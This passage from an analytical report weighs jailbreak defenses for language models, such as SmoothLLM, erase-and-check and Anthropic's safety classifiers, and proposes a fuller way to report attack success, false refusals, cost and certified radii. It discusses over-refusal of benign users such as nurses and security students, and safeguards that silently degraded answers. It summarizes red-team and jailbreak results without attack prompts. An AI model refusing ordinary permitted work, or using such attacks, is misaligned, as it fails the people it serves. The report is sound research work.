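| Erase-and-check | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SemanticSmooth | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| DR-Smoothing | 0 | 10 | 11 |

A filter check usually takes less compute than an answer because the filter only has to produce a label. The voting methods also need a way to judge the answers. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM performed better when the safety model Llama Guard judged the answers instead of a phrase-matching rule, but running this second model makes the defense use much more compute.

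Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM needed almost no extra memory because it runs every copy of the prompt on the same model, whereas WildGuard and similar filters have to load a model of their own.

Average delay also understates the effect on the user's experience. Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. SmoothLLM can't do this because it needs finished answers before it can vote. Erase-and-check finishes its checks before the answer begins, so the user waits at the start but can then read along. RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens, which should keep the wait short.

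A defense's extra steps can also fail, and an error leaves a benign user without an answer, just as a refusal does. When Pratap and colleagues ran self-denoised smoothing, 43 of 600 conversations (7.2%) ended in processing errors. These tests used jailbreak prompts in a research setup, so a commercial system might fail less often.

### Who loses most

Some people would run into these problems repeatedly, which an average refusal rate doesn't show. A filter that reacts to particular words will keep refusing people whose work involves those words, such as nurses asking about overdoses or computer security students. If a defense refuses 3% of benign prompts overall, most users may never notice, but a few may find the model nearly useless for their work.

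What users lose probably also depends on their language. SmoothLLM's edits leave many English words readable because they have several letters. Chinese words often have only one or two characters, so replacing one character can remove half of a word or all of it. SemanticSmooth's translation step includes a request for the answer in English, so someone who writes in Spanish could get an English reply.

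Long documents make several of these problems worse. Ten copies of a 50,000-token contract come to half a million tokens of input. Random edits at 5% or 10% would almost certainly change some of the contract's many names, dates and amounts, so the model might still summarize the general terms accurately but get a payment date wrong. Rewriting the contract ten times would be slow, and a defense that summarizes the input could drop the clause the user wants to ask about.

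None of these studies separately measures how perturbation affects code, long documents or benign prompts in other languages. Evidence on current models is also missing. Pratap and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 but chose not to measure refusals of benign prompts.

Newer models might tolerate typos better and be less likely to refuse the mosquito question. But users may also rely more on capable models for code, long documents and exact figures, where small changes do the most harm. As estimates for newer models, the losses measured on Vicuna and Llama 2 could therefore be too high for casual questions and too low for demanding work.

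### What better settings can recover

Defenders of smoothing reply that operators can recover most of the loss by adding less noise or by answering the original prompt, as DR-Smoothing and a SmoothLLM variant by Robey and colleagues do.

Lowering the noise to 5% helps, but the 12-digit order number is still wrong almost half the time. Answering the original prompt solves that problem, but it requires one more run of the model and exposes the model to any attack that passes the vote.

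False refusals remain because the vote still depends on the altered copies. A learned policy can reduce them, but it helps least with harmless prompts that look like attacks. An operator could also raise the number of copies that must be refused before the prompt is rejected, but this would let more attacks through.

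## How to report the trade-off

Papers on input-perturbation defenses often summarize the trade-off with one attack success rate and one accuracy figure. No agreed format exists for reporting more, but researchers and AI companies already use most of the parts a good format would need. The proposal below combines those parts.

Two correct numbers can mislead if they come from different settings, like SmoothLLM's attack results for swaps and its accuracy results for patches. Even a matched pair describes only one setting. RESTA, for example, preserved nearly all of Vicuna's instruction-following with weak noise but stopped more PAIR attacks with strong noise, so results from either noise level alone would give a poor idea of the defense.

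### Curves and equal false refusal rates

An operating curve shows how protection and harm to ordinary users change as a defense gets stronger. A researcher could draw one for SmoothLLM by testing several values of q, the percentage of characters changed, and plotting the attack success rate against the false refusal rate at each. A second curve, with task accuracy in place of the false refusal rate, would show how much the defense worsens answers. For a safety filter, the researcher would vary the score at which it blocks a prompt.

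Suppose defense A lets through 5% of attacks and refuses 8% of benign prompts, while defense B lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 2% of benign prompts. Neither is clearly better. But if B lets through only 3% of attacks when made strict enough to refuse 8% of benign prompts, B is the better choice at that refusal rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a matched comparison on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then had people try to jailbreak both. On Anthropic's own traffic, however, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Systems that refuse equal shares of one set of benign prompts can refuse different shares of another, so a paper should name the set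 it used and report the refusal rate on a second set.

Researchers should also choose settings on different prompts from the ones they report results on. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they picked the weights that gave the lowest attack success on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so tuning on the test set probably had little effect there. The problem is more serious in SmoothLLM's headline chart.

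### Simple baselines

Every comparison should include no defense, a plain safety filter and a system that refuses everything. The last is useless as a product but helpful as a baseline, because an operator could also refuse a random share r of all prompts. If the undefended system has attack success rate A and false refusal rate F, random refusals change them to

attack success = A(1 − r) and false refusals = F + r(1 − F)

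A defense should do better than this at the same false refusal rate. The table applies this test to average results reported by Mai and colleagues for SmoothLLM and by Feng and colleagues for the two audio defenses.

| Defense | False refusals, before → after | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, random refusals | Attack success, defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 15% → 24% | 41% | 37% | 33% |
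| Audio input guard | 17.1% → 30.7% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| Audio defensive prompt | 17.1% → 46.1% | 24.5% | 15.9% | 6.4% |

SmoothLLM and the input guard each beat random refusals by only about four percentage points. The defensive prompt beat random refusals by more than nine points, although its false refusal rate looks the worst. Both studies used benign prompts that sound harmful or share a topic with harmful ones, so the defenses would probably beat random refusals by more on everyday traffic.

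### Repeated attempts and small samples

If a defense stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Real attempts are seldom independent. Harmful requests simply read aloud succeeded 7.1% of the time, so at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 77% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' tests, trying 20 voices and languages succeeded only 45.8% of the time, presumably because some requests fail however often an attacker tries them. An attacker who learns from each refusal, on the other hand, could do better than independent attempts would. It is therefore best to measure success after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 5 and 20. Feng and colleagues plot a curve of this kind and also report the attacker's time per request, which was about 75 seconds for trying 20 voices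 and 12 seconds for a role-play.

Small tests leave a lot of room for luck. If an attack fails in all 50 tests, the upper limit on its true success rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299 tests without a success. Showing that a false refusal rate is below 0.05% would similarly take about 6,000 benign prompts without a refusal. Many tests of perturbation defenses used only 50 or 100 requests, so papers should print the counts next to the percentages.

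### Refusals per attack stopped

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a small rise in false refusals can affect many people. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. A defense that raises the false refusal rate by five percentage points refuses about 50,000 more of the 999,000 benign requests. If it also cuts attack success from 20% to 5%, it stops 150 more attacks, or about one for every 333 extra false refusals.

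In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, the number is

(rise in false refusals × (1 − h)) / (drop in attack success × h)

If one request in 100,000 were harmful, the same defense would refuse more than 33,000 benign requests for each attack it stopped. Published studies can supply the two changes, but only the operator can estimate h.

Whether 333 is too many depends on the harm. It would be absurd for blocking rude jokes but might be reasonable for blocking help with a biological weapon. The number is also based on attempts rather than attackers, and someone whose first attempt fails can try again.

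### Losses that an average hides

A paper should give the false refusal rate for each kind of task and user it tested, or at least for the worst affected, because the overall rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. For example, if nurses send 5% of a system's benign prompts, and the system refuses 41% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is only 3%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a real case of concentrated loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that such safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy in independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

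The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, where the effect on the average was tiny. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to the weaker model was 17.6%. The overall rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of tasks, yet the average was less than a point below the rate for the tasks Fable 5 handled itself. (The diverted tasks may also have differed in difficulty.)

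Some losses don't appear in refusal counts. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Users couldn't see when this happened. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company's later explanation that invisible safeguards had let it ship quickly with "very few false positives" but were "the wrong tradeoff". Perturbation defenses can cause a similar hidden loss when the model answers a damaged prompt, so researchers also need to measure the quality of answers to accepted prompts.

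Delay can be misleading for a related reason. Feng and colleagues found that the defensive prompt cut the average time for requests that all ten audio models answered from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds. They attribute this to shorter answers. The two averages also cover different requests, because all ten models answered 23 requests without the defense but only two with it. A fair comparison would time the same requests with and without the defense and report answer lengths.

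### How to state a certificate

A certified radius means little without the conditions behind it. A full statement would give:

- what the certificate covers, such as a filter's label or the model's answer
- the permitted changes, such as replacing tokens anywhere or adding them at the end
- the radius, and whether it is an average
- the confidence level and the number of random copies
- the decision threshold
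- the false refusal rate at that same threshold

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that they certified a GPT-4o filter on AdvBench to an average radius of 2.02, using random token replacement. A fuller version would add that the certified changes are token replacements anywhere in the prompt, that the result covers 50 requests with a million copies of each at 99% confidence, and that the threshold is 0.000046. Most importantly, it would state that the false refusal rate at this threshold is unknown.

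The statement should also make clear whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average, as with the quick test by Zargarbashi and colleagues. A paper should also define which model runs it counts. The quick test uses 1,950 times fewer runs than ordinary smoothing for the certification step alone, but 39 times fewer if the count includes the runs needed to choose a label.

### Deployed classifiers as a yardstick

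Safety classifiers are an alternative to perturbation defenses, so their published drawbacks are a useful comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later versions. The first uses separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt. The two-stage versions run a check that takes little compute on every exchange and a stronger one only on suspicious exchanges. In the newest, the light check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values. In the table, a jailbreak counts if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

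| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the newest system adds about 1% to the model's own compute, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. SmoothLLM with ten copies adds about 900%. The newest system's refusal rate is also far below any published for a perturbation defense, even counting any correct refusals of harmful queries. But these classifiers cover only a few dangerous topics, while SmoothLLM is meant to stop jailbreaks on any subject, so a general defense would probably have to refuse more.

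Cunningham and colleagues compare the new 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the first is a percentage of queries and the second is a percentage of conversations. In their table, the improvement over the separate classifiers is only from 0.073% to 0.050%.

The evidence that the newest system resists attacks best is also weaker than it looks from the large query counts. Testers found one jailbreak against that system, and a second would have given it a higher rate per query than either of the two middle systems. Even the gap between the first and last rows could be due to chance. If both systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favorable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty rules between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty program found jailbreaks that worked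 across the target questions against the two-stage system without a probe, although nobody in the program had found one.

Anthropic's later announcements are less complete and don't give enough information to place a system on an operating curve. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases and flags more benign coding requests, but it doesn't say how many more. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, but it didn't give the starting rate or the share of harmful requests that the new version misses. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

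### Whether to combine the numbers into one score

Operators have to choose one system, and a combined score makes the choice easier. Wang and colleagues rank 13 safeguard setups by the average of five measures: attack success, the share of attacks the safeguard itself lets pass, delay, memory use and false positives. They scale each measure from 0 for the worst setup to 1 for the best.

Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, ranked first, while GuardReasoner applied to prompts ranked last despite having the lowest attack success. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. With equal weight on attack success and false positives and none on the other measures, GuardReasoner applied to answers would rise from eleventh place to first.

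The formula would also give the highest score to the simplest baseline, a system that instantly refuses every request. That system would get full marks on everything except false positives, for a score of 0.80. Adding this system to the comparison would change the scaling and leave Prompt Guard with about 0.76.

One remedy is to set limits before averaging. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks does something similar. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. But if the first score is zero, the rating stops there, so high scores on the others can't make up for it. A ranking of defenses could likewise exclude any system whose false refusal rate is above a stated limit.

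People also disagree about what counts as a false refusal. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, refusing a legitimate drug researcher may not be an error, because the company deliberately blocks professional work that could also help an attacker. The researcher would still see it as a refusal of a harmless request. Companies could publish two false-refusal rates, one based on their own rules and one based on independent reviewers' judgments of users' aims.

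It would make sense for researchers to publish the separate measures and for operators to weight them to suit their own users. This arrangement would give users little say, and an operator has reasons to care more about a public scandal than about thousands of small refusals. For the most severe harms, a regulator might reasonably set a minimum level of protection. Whoever sets the weights should publish them before seeing the results.

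### A reporting table for SmoothLLM

The table below uses the proposed format for SmoothLLM on Llama 3. Blank cells mean the cited studies give no usable number. The rows combine results from three studies with different settings, so they don't describe a single system and can't be used to draw an operating curve.

| Measure | No defense | SmoothLLM | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success, prepared suffixes | 13% | 2% | Wang and colleagues; 100 requests, 10% swaps |
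| TAP success, adapting to replies | 13% | 14% | Wang and colleagues; 100 requests, 10% swaps |
| Success with full access | 100% | 36% | Chen and colleagues; 50 requests, keyword judge |
| Success within 20 attempts | | | |
| Success at a fixed false refusal rate | | | |
| False refusals, ordinary prompts | | | |
| False refusals, prompts that sound harmful | 19% | 36% | Mai and colleagues; 500 prompts, original plus two altered copies |
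| False refusals, worst-affected group | | | |
| Task accuracy | 66% | 65% | Mai and colleagues; 570 questions, original plus two altered copies |
| Extra GPU memory | 0 | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Certified radius, filter's label only | | 3.16 replaced characters, on average | Chen and colleagues; 50 requests, a million copies each, threshold 0.000046 |
| False refusals at the certificate's threshold | | | |
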